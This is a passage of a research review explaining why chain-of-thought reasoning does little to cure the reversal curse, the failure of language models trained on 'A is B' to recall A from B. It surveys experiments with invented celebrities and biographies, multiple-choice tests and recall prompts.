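# Why chain-of-thought does not cure the reversal curse in language models

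## The reversal curse, and why reasoning might be expected to fix it

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model trained on "A is B" to produce A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and showed that a model can learn that a certain person directed a certain film, answer questions about the person, and still do no better than chance at saying who directed the film. Yet models easily reverse the same sentence when it is in the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning might therefore be expected to fix the problem, because the model could write down what it has learned and then work from that text. In practice, this helps the strongest models a good deal on facts from Wikipedia, but much less on isolated, invented facts.

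### Background

Most large language models generate text from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They learn by next-token prediction. The model receives the opening of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, the probability of a text is a product,

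p(x₁, …, x_L) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

in which each factor depends only on earlier tokens. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this gives the training signal a direction. The sentence "A is B" trains the model to predict B from a context containing A. It does not directly train the model to predict A from a context containing B.

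Developers do most of this training on a huge general collection of text. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, chosen set, and experimenters often use it to put new facts into a model. A model's in-weights knowledge consists of the facts it has stored in its parameters through training, while in-context information consists of facts in the text it is currently reading, including its own earlier output. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) found that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, generalizes from these two sources in different ways.

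Chain-of-thought is text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) elicited it with a prompt containing a few worked examples with written-out steps, and tested it on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering without such examples in the prompt. This reasoning is usually called thinking.

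### The experiment with invented celebrities

In the first of their three experiments, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Neither the director nor the film exists, so a model can have learned the fact only from the experimenters. GPT-4 supplied the names and descriptions, and according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), pairing them at random kept the facts from clashing or overlapping with anything in the models' earlier training.

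The dataset had three subsets of 30 facts each. In one, the name always came before the description, as with Daphne Barrington. In another, the description came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne"). The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, and served only as a training aid, since a model might learn from it that facts of this sort appear in both orders. The researchers also used data augmentation, which means adding rewritten or derived versions of facts to the training data, in this case 30 paraphrases of every fact that kept the original order. That made 900 documents for each one-order subset and 1,800 for the subset with both orders, 3,600 in all. Each document was a short sentence that mentioned no more than one celebrity.

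After fine-tuning, the researchers tested the models on ten unseen phrasings of each fact in each one-order subset. The answer to a forward question, such as "Who is Daphne Barrington?", came second in the training text. The answer to a reverse question, such as "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", came first. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The upper rows are averages over several runs of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). The lower rows come from a single run of the smallest (350 million parameters) on a larger dataset, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases per fact.

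| Model and training order | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-175B, name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3-175B, description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3-350M, larger dataset, name first | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3-350M, larger dataset, description first | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The low forward scores in the name-first rows are partly an artifact of scoring, since matching a whole description word for word is much harder than matching a name. No similar artifact explains the low scores in the reverse column. A model that picked one of a subset's 30 names at random would have scored 3.3%.

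A model could still score zero for a shallow reason. In the name-first subset, the name always opens the sentence, so the model gets no practice at producing it as an answer and might be unable to output any such name. When Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) reused the dataset in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, they guarded against this by also training their model to output names from the list at random. Berglund and colleagues instead compared the probability the model gave to the correct name after the description with the probability it gave to a randomly chosen wrong name. If training had created even a faint link from film to director, the correct name should have been more probable.

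The correct name was not significantly more probable than the wrong one. The comparison covered GPT-3 models of four sizes, with three training runs each, and there was no significant difference in any of the twelve runs on either of two statistical tests. In one run of the 175-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the wrong one, or roughly one chance in 35,000 against one in 29,000. The wrong name was slightly more probable on average in eleven of the twelve runs. That is probably noise, but it is hardly evidence of a weak link that a better prompt could amplify.

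Reverse accuracy also stayed near zero across a range of learning rates and batch sizes, and in Llama-7b, a model from a different developer. The paraphrases and the facts in both orders were meant to help but did not. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the celebrities with instructions about how to answer a question. Llama-1 models followed more than 80% of these instructions when the question came before the answer, but fewer than 7% when the answer came first. The researchers attributed the successes in the answer-first case to chance.

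Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result can't rule out some untested set-up that works. They also fine-tuned on synthetic sentences, which is not how models learn most of their facts. But they cite work by Grosse and colleagues on models of up to 52 billion parameters that had only gone through ordinary pretraining. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much each training example influences a given output, and found that examples in the matching order had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. GPT-4's uneven answers about celebrities and their parents also suggest that the curse is not limited to fine-tuning on synthetic sentences. The effect appears in newer models too. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a recent model built for reasoning, on one direction of facts from a collection called T-REx, it scored 100% forward and 0% in reverse.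 However, they limited answers to 32 tokens, so the result shows that the curse persists in such a model but doesn't show that reasoning fails to fix it.

### When "B is A" follows from "A is B"

Berglund and colleagues describe the failure as partly one of logic. Identity is symmetric, so if A is B, then B is A. This holds only when "is" expresses identity, and in English it often doesn't. Commenters on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objected that "Socrates is a man" only places Socrates in a group, so it doesn't follow that any given man is Socrates. One of them offered the rule of thumb that "the" after the verb suggests identity and "a" suggests membership.

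Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions explains why the rule works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that a sentence about "the F" implies that there is exactly one F. "The director of 'A Journey Through Time'" therefore picks out one person. A training sentence that identifies that person as Daphne Barrington is enough to answer the question of who directed the film, while "Daphne Barrington is a director" would not be.

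Many facts use some other verb or relation, and swapping the two names in those is wrong. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gives a more general definition. Let R be a relation that holds between a and b, and let R⁻¹ be its inverse. The model handles "a R b" well but has trouble with "b R⁻¹ a". The inverse of "is greater than" is "is less than", so a model that inferred "B is greater than A" from "A is greater than B" would be wrong. "Is a friend of" is usually its own inverse. "X is the mother of Y" implies that Y is X's child, but not that Y is X's son. Jeon and colleagues add that if a test swaps the terms where the original fact does not support it, the test may be measuring over-reversal, the opposite fault.

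Even when the inverse is valid, the reversed question can have several right answers. If a mother has three sons, any of them is a correct answer to "Who is her son?", not just the one the experimenters had in mind. The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description fits only one person.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the reversal curse does not come from models being unsure whether a relation can be inverted. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on generated sentences about invented people. For some people, the text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A"; for others, it included only the father sentence. The researchers then asked about the second group, "Who is the son of A?" Under good training conditions, the models answered more than 95% of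 these questions correctly, although no training sentence had called those people sons. They had learned how "father" and "son" relate. But that question gives A and asks for B, which is the order of the training sentence. When the questions gave B and asked for A, accuracy dropped sharply. The models were small and the sentences followed templates, so the exact numbers may not generalize, but the models could use the inverse relation, so a lack of logic does not explain their failure to get from B to A.

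### The hope: write the fact down, then turn it round

Answering a reverse question from memory involves retrieval, which gets a stored fact out of the weights and into text, and inference, which derives a conclusion from facts already in the text. The inference is easy in the running example. Given the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a person or a language model can say who directed the film. In a forum discussion of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, one of the researchers described the curse as a case where models reason in a human-like way from facts in the prompt but not from facts learned in training.

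Chain-of-thought seems well suited to bridging that gap, since whatever the model writes becomes in-context information for everything after it. A model asked about the film could first write out the sentence about Daphne Barrington and then read the name off it. Some evidence suggests that written steps do work this way. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had GPT-4 go through its usual steps but write uninformative text in place of the intermediate results. Performance fell to about the level of prompting without chain-of-thought, which suggests that the content of the written steps helped, not merely the extra computation.

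Writing out steps can also help a model recall stored facts. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models to recite a relevant passage from memory before answering. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need more than one document, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM got 20.5% exactly right when it answered directly, 23.7% with ordinary chain-of-thought and 26.5% with recitation. Both chain-of-thought and recitation used a majority vote over 20 attempts, so voting does not explain the difference between them. Chaudhry and colleagues base their more recent training method on the same idea, that a model can write out knowledge stored in its weights and use it in its reasoning.

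Sun and colleagues explain recitation with the example of a student asked for the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read a sentence that states it, but can recite "3.14159 26535" and count to the last 5. This works because the question mentions π, which is where the memorized string begins. A reverse question gives the film, but the memorized sentence begins with "Daphne Barrington", so the model must produce the answer before it can recite the fact.

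So this fix depends on the model retrieving the forward fact from the description alone. This is inverse search, which means finding the entity that has a given attribute when the training text always put the entity first. Jeon and colleagues are sceptical for this reason. They argue that chain-of-thought can help a model use evidence already in its context, but does not guarantee that the model will recall the evidence from its weights when asked a reverse question.

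A model can fail in this way even when the fact is in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as encoded if the model can complete it when given the text that originally preceded it. By that test, a model that continues "Daphne Barrington is the director of" with the right title has encoded the fact, even if it cannot say who directed the film when asked. They therefore treat the reversal curse as a problem of recall.

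A model may be able to avoid inverse search if it has learned other facts that lead to the answer. Suppose the training text had also said that "A Journey Through Time" won a certain prize, and that the prize went to Daphne Barrington. A model could then go from the film to the prize and from the prize to her, using each fact in the direction it was trained. Chaudhry and colleagues call a reversal non-strict when a chain of other trained facts leads to the answer, and strict when no such chain exists. The reversals of the facts about invented celebrities are all strict.

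The remaining option is to guess. A model can propose candidate names one by one and check each with a forward lookup ("What did Daphne Barrington direct?"), a procedure known as generate-and-verify. The model never has to find the name from the description, but this works only if the right name is among the candidates and the model recognizes it.

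## Controlled experiments: reasoning rescues other tasks but not reverse lookup

Testing whether written steps help a model search its memory in reverse requires knowing what the model has read and in what order, which is nearly impossible for a model trained on the internet. If such a model correctly answers whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year, it may have worked this out from his birth year or seen the same question before. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Writing out a fact first made these models far better at several kinds of question about those people. But the models almost never identified a person from their attributes, and it is hard to think of a written step that would have helped.

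### The invented population

The main dataset covers 100,000 people. Each has a name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. The researchers drew these independently at random, except that the employer determines the employer's city. A biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and the wording of each comes from a set of about 50 templates. The name always comes first, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." In the rest of her biography, Anya grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

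Models trained on only one biography per person learned the facts in a form that was hard to use. After fine-tuning on questions, they correctly answered 9.7% of simple ones such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Models trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled in each, correctly answered more than 96%. The classification and comparison tests used models trained on this more varied text. Those models could recall nearly every birth date and 98% of the majors, so they rarely failed the tests because they lacked the facts.

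For each type of question, the researchers split the population in two. They trained the models on questions and answers about people in one half and tested them on people in the other. The training data included the biographies of the people in the test half, but no questions of that type about them. A model can reach 100% on the training half just by memorizing answers, but a high score on the test half means that it learned a procedure and can apply it to facts stored elsewhere in its weights.

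### Where written steps help

The classification and comparison questions need a stored fact and one simple operation on it. A classification question might ask whether Anya was born in an even month, and a comparison question might ask whether her major is luckier than that of another invented person, Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg. "Luckiness" is an arbitrary score from 0 to 99 that the researchers gave to each of 100 majors, with Communications at 28 and Music at 99.

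Some models learned to answer these questions directly. Others learned from a mixture in which about half of the examples included a hint, a short statement of the relevant attributes before the answer. For example, if the question is how much luckier Anya's major is than Sabrina's, the hint is "Communications; Music" and the answer is −71. At test time the model had to write the hint itself, so the hint is a very short chain-of-thought. A marker in the prompt indicated whether to write one, so the researchers could test the same model with and without hints.

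The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a small GPT-2-style model after training on questions about 50,000 people.

| Question | Guessing | Never saw hints | Trained with hints, answers directly | Trained with hints, writes one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Is one person's birth month later than another's? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
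| Is one person's major luckier than another's? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

The effect is clearest in ranking majors. A model that never saw hints got 53.9%, hardly better than guessing, while a model that wrote out the two majors first got 99.6%. The gap is much smaller for classifying months as even or odd, but learning to answer directly took a lot of training, even though the rule covers only twelve months. After training on 10,000 people, the model got only 75.9% of these questions right without a hint, compared with 94.2% with one.

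Training with hints did little to improve direct answers. The model trained on hints scored only 55.0% on ranking majors when it had to answer without them, so it had not learned to look up the majors without writing them out. More practice at recalling majors didn't help either. A model first fine-tuned to answer questions such as what major Anya studied scored 53.6% when it ranked majors directly. Padding the answer with meaningless words, which gives a model more tokens to compute with but no new information, made no noticeable difference, so the model needed to write out the majors themselves.

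Allen-Zhu and Li somewhat overstate how badly models do when answering directly. They write that ranking 100 majors without hints barely beats guessing, even with 2.5 million training samples. But in their largest experiment, which used a 5.5-times-larger model and a population of 5 million, ranking with that many samples reached 69.7% without hints and 94.4% with them. Their claim does hold for subtracting luckiness scores, where the same model got 1.2% without hints and 78.9% with them. So for some questions, huge amounts of training can partly replace the written step, though very inefficiently.

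These results concern facts stored in a model's weights. GPT-4 could correctly answer whether two small numbers in its prompt had an even sum without first writing the sum down. But when asked in a 2023 test for a bare yes or no on whether a celebrity was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time, even though it could give 99% of the same celebrities' birth dates correctly. In the published examples, GPT-4 corrected this kind of mistake once it wrote the date down.

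### The hint is a forward lookup

In every successful case, the model produces the hint by recalling an attribute of a person named in the question. For example, the question mentions Anya and the biographies start with her name, so the model only has to continue from her name to "Communications". This ordinary forward lookup puts her major into the context, where the model can easily compare it with another.

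A simple calculation shows how much depends on this lookup. Suppose the model writes the correct hint with probability h, always answers correctly after a correct hint, and otherwise guesses with success rate g. Its accuracy should then be

accuracy = h + (1 − h)g.

After training on 10,000 people, 91.0% of the model's hints about birth months were right. Assuming a 50% chance of guessing correctly when the hint is wrong, the formula predicts 95.5% accuracy on the even-month question, close to the measured 94.2%. A question about two people needs two correct hints, so the formula uses h² instead of h, the share of hints that are right. For subtracting one birth month from another, Allen-Zhu and Li calculate 64.2% accuracy, based on 78.1% of hints being right and an 8.3% chance of guessing the answer. The model scored 61.5%.

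A hint helps less when recall is worse. The models had more trouble recalling the day of the month someone was born, and only 69.0% of their hints about it were correct. Their accuracy at ranking two people by that day was 56.7% without a hint and 80.0% with one. The step after the lookup can also limit accuracy. After training on 10,000 people, the model wrote 82.5% of its hints about majors correctly but got only 21.6% of the luckiness subtractions right, presumably because it had not yet learned all the scores. This problem disappeared with 50,000 people, so more training could fix the inference step as long as the lookup worked.

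Models also recall the facts within a biography mainly in the order they appeared in the text. In one version of the biographies, the employer always came before the city. According to the slides for *Physics of Language Models*, models asked to give both scored 98% when asked for the employer first and 5% when asked for the city first. The slides also report that a model with perfect recall of full birth dates could give only about 20% of birth years on their own, because it had learned to produce the year after the month and day.

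Writing out intermediate steps can fix both problems. The model can write "October 2, 1996" and take the year from it, or write the employer before the city and then swap them. Both questions contain Anya's name, so the model can start where her biography starts, but a reverse question leaves the name out.

### Inverse search fails under every kind of augmentation

Allen-Zhu and Li tested inverse search with ten tasks. They used five sets of clues, and for each set they asked either for the person's first name or for the full name. The clues were

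- the birth date;
- the birth date and birth city;
- the major, university and employer;
- the major, university, employer and birth city;
- all six attributes.

Some of these questions have more than one right answer, because the dataset has 100,000 people and only 67,200 possible birth dates, an average of about 1.5 people per date. The first version of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) argues that a successful search should still score well above zero. A rough calculation supports this, since a perfect searcher that picked at random among everyone born on the given date would name the intended person about half the time. Questions that give all six attributes almost never have more than one right answer. Asking only for the first name makes the task easier still, because there are just 400 first names.

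The models scored close to zero on all ten tasks, including the one that gives all six attributes and asks only for a first name. The researchers had trained them on the same questions, with correct answers, for half of the population, so the training included the question format and many examples of names as answers. This makes it less likely that the models failed because they had never had to output such a name as an answer, which was a concern with the invented celebrities.

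The researchers also taught the questions in two ways. Some models learned the biographies first and then the questions. Others learned everyone's biographies together with reverse questions about half the people, a method that had worked better for ordinary recall when the biographies were less varied. The researchers tried two ratios of questions to biographies and kept the better result, but accuracy stayed near zero. Switching to the Llama architecture made no difference, and neither did training larger GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models on biographies of up to 5 million people, each reworded many times.

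Augmenting the forward text also failed, even with five biographies per person, shuffled sentences, and the full name at the start of every sentence. In that version, a name often comes straight after an attribute, as it would in reverse training: one sentence ends with "October 2, 1996" and the next begins with "Anya Briar Forger". A plausible explanation for the failure is that Anya's name has appeared earlier in the biography, so the model can predict the next mention by copying it, without learning any link from the date to the person.

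Accuracy improved only when the pretraining text gave at least one attribute before the name's first appearance. For example, a biography might open with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and name Anya in the second sentence, in the third, or at the very end. The model then cannot copy the name from earlier text and must use the attributes to predict it. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this no longer counts as inverse search, since the text presents the knowledge in the order that the question needs. As a control, it shows that the same kind of model can learn to go from a date to a name if its pretraining text gives them in that order. Without such text, training on reverse questions about half the population did not teach the model to answer them for the other half.

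### Did anyone try a hint for inverse search?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", with accuracy at virtually 0% "regardless of the prompts". Their abstract says this right after explaining that chain-of-thought rescues classification and comparison. Readers can easily infer that they tried chain-of-thought on inverse search too, and later papers have cited the work as showing failure even with chain-of-thought.

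But Allen-Zhu and Li report no such experiment on the invented population. In their appendix on inverse search, they train the model either by fine-tuning it on the questions after pretraining or by mixing the questions with the biographies, and in both cases it answers directly with a name. They train with hints only on classification and comparison. They report using chain-of-thought for only one reverse task, in which GPT-4 used verse numbers to find the Bible verse before a given one. They explain that this method consists of forward lookups and is not truly inverse search.

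In the controlled experiments, models trained on name-first text couldn't directly produce a name from attributes. Whether they could do so by writing out steps is untested.

A useful hint for inverse search could not be just another fact about the person. In the hardest of the classification and comparison tasks, the hint worked because it added something the question lacked. The inverse search questions that list all six attributes already contain everything in the biographies about Anya except her name. A hint that includes her name contains the answer, so the model would have to find the name before writing the hint. A hint that recites the original biography has the same problem, because the biography begins with "Anya Briar Forger". In the formula above, h would then be the model's accuracy at inverse search, which is near zero. The chance of guessing a full name is also near zero,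 so the formula predicts no benefit.

A hint could instead contain wrong names along with the right one, as in generate-and-verify. The model would check each name by recalling the birth date, a forward lookup that these models do well, so in principle this avoids the problem. But this experiment has too many people for that to work without some way to narrow down the candidates. A name and a birth date take roughly ten tokens, and the models could handle 512 tokens at a time, so one attempt could cover about 50 of the 100,000 people.

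The numbers would be very different for Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, because these came in groups of 30. A model that could list the 30 names in a group and reliably recall each description would find the right name. Whether chain-of-thought can help with a strict reversal therefore depends partly on the number of candidates, and a near-zero score on 100,000 people is little evidence of how a model would do in a search among 30.

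### A direct test with worked examples

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, tested chain-of-thought directly on reverse questions. They used LLaMA-7B, an openly available model, and 1,513 facts about real celebrities and their parents from the dataset of Berglund and colleagues. They trained four copies of the model for 30 epochs (passes through the data), each on the facts written in a different sentence form. With A as the celebrity and B as the parent, the forms were "A's father is B" (or "mother"), "A is B's child", "B is A's father" (or "mother") and "B's child is A".

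The researchers then asked each model eight questions about every pair. Four gave the child and asked for the parent, and the other four did the reverse. They varied the wording as well as the direction to test whether the reversal curse comes from the order of the names or from a failure to understand that "father" and "child" describe the same relationship from two sides.

Without chain-of-thought, accuracy depended almost entirely on the order of the names. The model trained on "B's child is A" correctly answered 99.27% of questions of the form "B is whose father?", although its training sentences never used the word "father". When the question was "Who is A's father?", its accuracy was 1.26%. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that models can learn an inverse relation and still fail to recall a name in the reverse direction.

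For the chain-of-thought test, Guo and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each combination of model and question, 32 in all. Each prompt contained five worked examples about other people, with answers that first stated the fact in the form the model had seen in training and then restated it to fit the question. If the model had trained on "A's father is B" and the question was "Who is B's child?", the worked answers followed the pattern "A's father is B. A is B's child." The comparison condition also had five examples, but with short direct answers, so any difference should come from the written reasoning.

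The table shows their accuracy percentages averaged over the questions in each direction. Each figure covers four questions, except the reverse figures in the top row, which cover only the two worded with "child".

| Training sentence | Forward, direct | Forward, with reasoning | Reverse, direct | Reverse, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A's father is B" | 96.5 | 98.9 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| "A is B's child" | 84.9 | 85.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
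| "B is A's father" | 97.5 | 98.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| "B's child is A" | 98.9 | 99.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The reasoning examples hardly changed the reverse scores, and two of the four averages went down. The model trained on "A is B's child" rose only from 1.45% to 1.52% on one reverse question, which is about one extra correct answer in 1,513. Every model still scored more than 80 percentage points lower on reverse questions than on forward ones.

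The prompts helped with some forward questions. The model trained on "A's father is B" improved from 92.47% to 99.87% when asked "Whose child is A?" The question gives A, so the model can recite its training sentence from the beginning and then translate "father" into "child". As in Anya's case, an easy inference follows a forward lookup. This approach fails if the recited sentence lacks the information needed to answer. On "A's father is whom?" (or "mother"), the model trained on "A is B's child" scored 62.86% without reasoning and 63.12% with it. Guo and colleagues attribute its low score to the training sentences, which mostly don't reveal whether B is the father or the mother.

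For the reverse questions, the worked examples demonstrate reasoning that the model can't start. When the question gives B and the training sentence was "A's father is B", the first word of the reasoning has to be A's name, which is the answer. Models trained with the parent first have the same problem when asked for A's father, because they have to begin by writing "B". In all four cases, the model has to recall the missing name before it can write the reasoning step. If it starts with the wrong name, it can reverse the sentence correctly and still give a wrong answer.

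One of the published patterns mistakenly restates the question "A is whose child?" as "A's child is B", which swaps parent and child. This affects only one of the four reverse questions for the two models trained with the parent first, and none for the other two models. The two affected models also scored below 5% on their other three reverse questions, where the patterns were correct, so the mistake can't explain the result.

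Guo and colleagues say their prompts elicit the "upper bound" of what chain-of-thought can do, because the reasoning matches both the training sentence and the question. That is reasonable if the model recites the fact only once, but too strong for chain-of-thought in general, since none of the examples showed the model how to propose several people, check each one and reject the wrong ones. Because prompting helped so little, the researchers then tried changing the order of the training text, which worked much better.

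### Small models, prompted models and trained reasoners

These experiments are now dated, and none of the models in them had been trained to reason at length before answering. Allen-Zhu and Li did their original work in 2023, mostly on 12-layer models, and their 2024 revision added larger ones that were still tiny by current standards. LLaMA-7B also dates from 2023.

In *Physics of Language Models*, a shortened version of the same paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still failed on their example questions in October 2024. They report the same failures for Gemini 2.0 and for Claude 3.5 and 3.7. This suggests that size alone did not remove the problem. But they give no accuracy rates for these newer models and don't mention how long the models could reason before answering, so the examples don't show how much reasoning helps.

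The models' age matters more for conclusions about reasoning than for the failure to recall a name directly, which Jeon and colleagues also found in a much newer model. A model trained only on biographies and short answers has not been trained to search its own memory. Five worked examples can show LLaMA-7B the format of a chain of thought, but they don't train it to detect a wrong name and try another.

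The experiments above did not measure how well a model checks its own guesses, which also matters for a model trained to reason. Chaudhry and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about its stored facts. By generating and verifying guesses, the model scored well above chance on strict reversals, but its checks were unreliable, and it still scored well below its result with the facts in its prompt.

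## What changes when the fact or the answer is in the context

Answering a reverse question takes several steps, and researchers can find out which one fails by putting either the fact or a few possible answers in the prompt. When the prompt contains the whole fact, the model only has to reverse it, and models almost always succeed. When the prompt contains only possible answers, the model does not have to produce a name but still has to recall what it knows. Models then do well if their training text put the names first, but no better than chance if it put the descriptions first.

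### The whole fact in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues repeated their celebrity experiment with GPT-3 models, but put each fact in the prompt instead of training the models on it. Each prompt included three solved examples. It then gave the fact in one order, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", followed by a question about who the director was and the first few words of an answer.

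The models with 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters reversed every statement, whether the name or the description came first. The 350-million-parameter model scored 100% on name-first statements and 96.67% on description-first ones, or one mistake in 30. After fine-tuning on similar facts, the smallest and largest models had both scored about 0% on reverse questions.

This test is easy, though, because the statement just before the question contains only one name. A model can answer by copying that name, without working out that "is" expresses identity.

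Copying is riskier when the statement contains two names. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, gave models prompts such as "The son of Michael is John. The father of John is". The right continuation is "Michael", but a model that copies the name from the same position in the first sentence will write "John". Over 1,000 examples, the publicly released GPT-2 gave the wrong name a much higher probability than the right one, while Mistral 7B, a larger and newer model, gave the right name the higher probability.

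Borazjanizadeh and McClelland also trained their own GPT-2 models on 12 to 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The preference for the wrong name grew stronger up to 30 million tokens and then weakened only slightly. They suggest that more training text may at first reinforce copying by position. So models have to learn to reverse a statement in the prompt, and a weak model may not have learned it. Larger models reverse statements in the prompt easily, so this failure can't explain why they show the reversal curse.

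### Only the possible answers in the prompt

A multiple-choice question lists the right name among its options without marking it as correct. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* compares such questions with open ones. The researchers fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' name-first and description-first facts, leaving out the subset that gave facts in both orders. They then asked about every celebrity in both directions, with and without four answer options. The wrong options came from the same subset as the right one, so a model could not rule them out as unfamiliar.

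The table gives scores for two of these models and for a 70-billion-parameter model that the researchers tested later. The multiple-choice columns show the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 25%. The open columns measure how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the response, so a low score above zero doesn't necessarily mean that any answer was fully correct.

| Model and training order | Open, forward | Open, reverse | Four options, forward | Four options, reverse |
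|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B-chat, name first | 95.6 | 2.2 | 66.8 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, name first | 91.5 | 0.6 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, name first | 94.8 | 3.3 | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat, description first | 91.0 | 5.7 | 27.8 | 25.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, description first | 94.2 | 5.8 | 22.3 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, description first | 95.8 | 5.5 | 26.7 | 24.1 |

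After name-first training, LLaMA2-13B-chat answered 2.2% of open reverse questions correctly, but 70.3% of multiple-choice ones. Some of those correct choices must have been lucky guesses. If the model knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 70.3% then implies that it knew the answer to about 60% of the questions.

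The likely reason is that the options let the model work from each name to its description. The model has trained on sentences that start with "Daphne Barrington", so when her name is among the options, it can recall what she directed and compare that with the film in the question. This resembles generate-and-verify, except that the researchers supply the candidates and include the right one, so the model never has to find a name from a description.

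The results after description-first training fit this explanation. For those models, going from a name to a description is the reverse direction, and LLaMA2-13B-chat scored only 5.7% on open questions in that direction. Trying to recall descriptions from the names in the options would therefore give the model almost no useful information.

Given a description such as "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'", LLaMA2-13B-chat named the right person 91.0% of the time when it had no options, but chose the right name from four options only 27.8% of the time. It could have recalled the name from the description, as before, and then picked the matching option. Seeing the names apparently led it to start from them instead, and it couldn't get from a name to the description.

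The researchers tested other explanations. The results don't fit a model that chooses the name that appeared most often alongside the description in training, regardless of order, because that strategy should work equally well after description-first training, and it doesn't. Damage to the models' general abilities is also unlikely, because fine-tuning changed their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by no more than two percentage points. The pattern extends beyond people's names. With invented novels and their plots, models could use the facts in multiple-choice questions only if the training text gave the title before the plot.

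*Delving into the Reversal Curse* concludes from the multiple-choice results that models understand A and B to be equivalent, and that the curse is probably a problem of backward recall. The results support the second conclusion better than the first. A model can choose the right name by recalling a description in the usual direction and noticing that it matches the one in the question, without having inferred "B is A" from its training text.

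### Asking the model to recall a fact first

The same researchers also tested a form of chain-of-thought on the multiple-choice questions. They told four of the fine-tuned models to "first recall and write down the most relevant fact you know" and then choose an option. They mainly wanted to see how the models approached the questions, so they counted how often the recalled fact started with a name.

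The recalled facts usually started with a name, even when the question gave a description and the names appeared only in the options. On those questions, 82.1% to 97.4% of the recalled facts started with a name after name-first training, depending on the model. After description-first training, the range was still 70.5% to 89.0%, although starting from the description would have been much more useful.

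The models had this habit before the fine-tuning. The researchers repeated the test with the original chat models and 149 real celebrities, after checking that the models could identify every one of them from a description. When the question gave a description, at least 90.9% of the recalled facts still started with a name. The researchers also measured how strongly different parts of the prompt influenced the answer, and found that names had more influence than descriptions in the models' middle and later layers.

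The recalled facts could also be false. In the training text, Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". When LLaMA2-13B-chat had to pick the composer from four names, it wrote that he was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and then chose him. The choice followed from what the model had written, but the model seems to have made up that statement by joining a name from the options to the description in the question.

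The researchers give the accuracy of these answers in an appendix and emphasize that name-first training still led to better results than description-first training. Comparing the scores with those for direct answers also shows that recalling a fact first could lower accuracy. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices for the four models.

| Training order and question | Answers directly | Recalls a fact first |
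|---|---|---|
| Name first, forward (gives the name) | 67 | 92 |
| Name first, reverse (gives the description) | 70 | 50 |
| Description first, forward (gives the description) | 27 | 40 |
| Description first, reverse (gives the name) | 27 | 25 |

After name-first training, writing a fact down helped a lot on forward questions. As with Allen-Zhu and Li's hints, the model can start from a name in the question.

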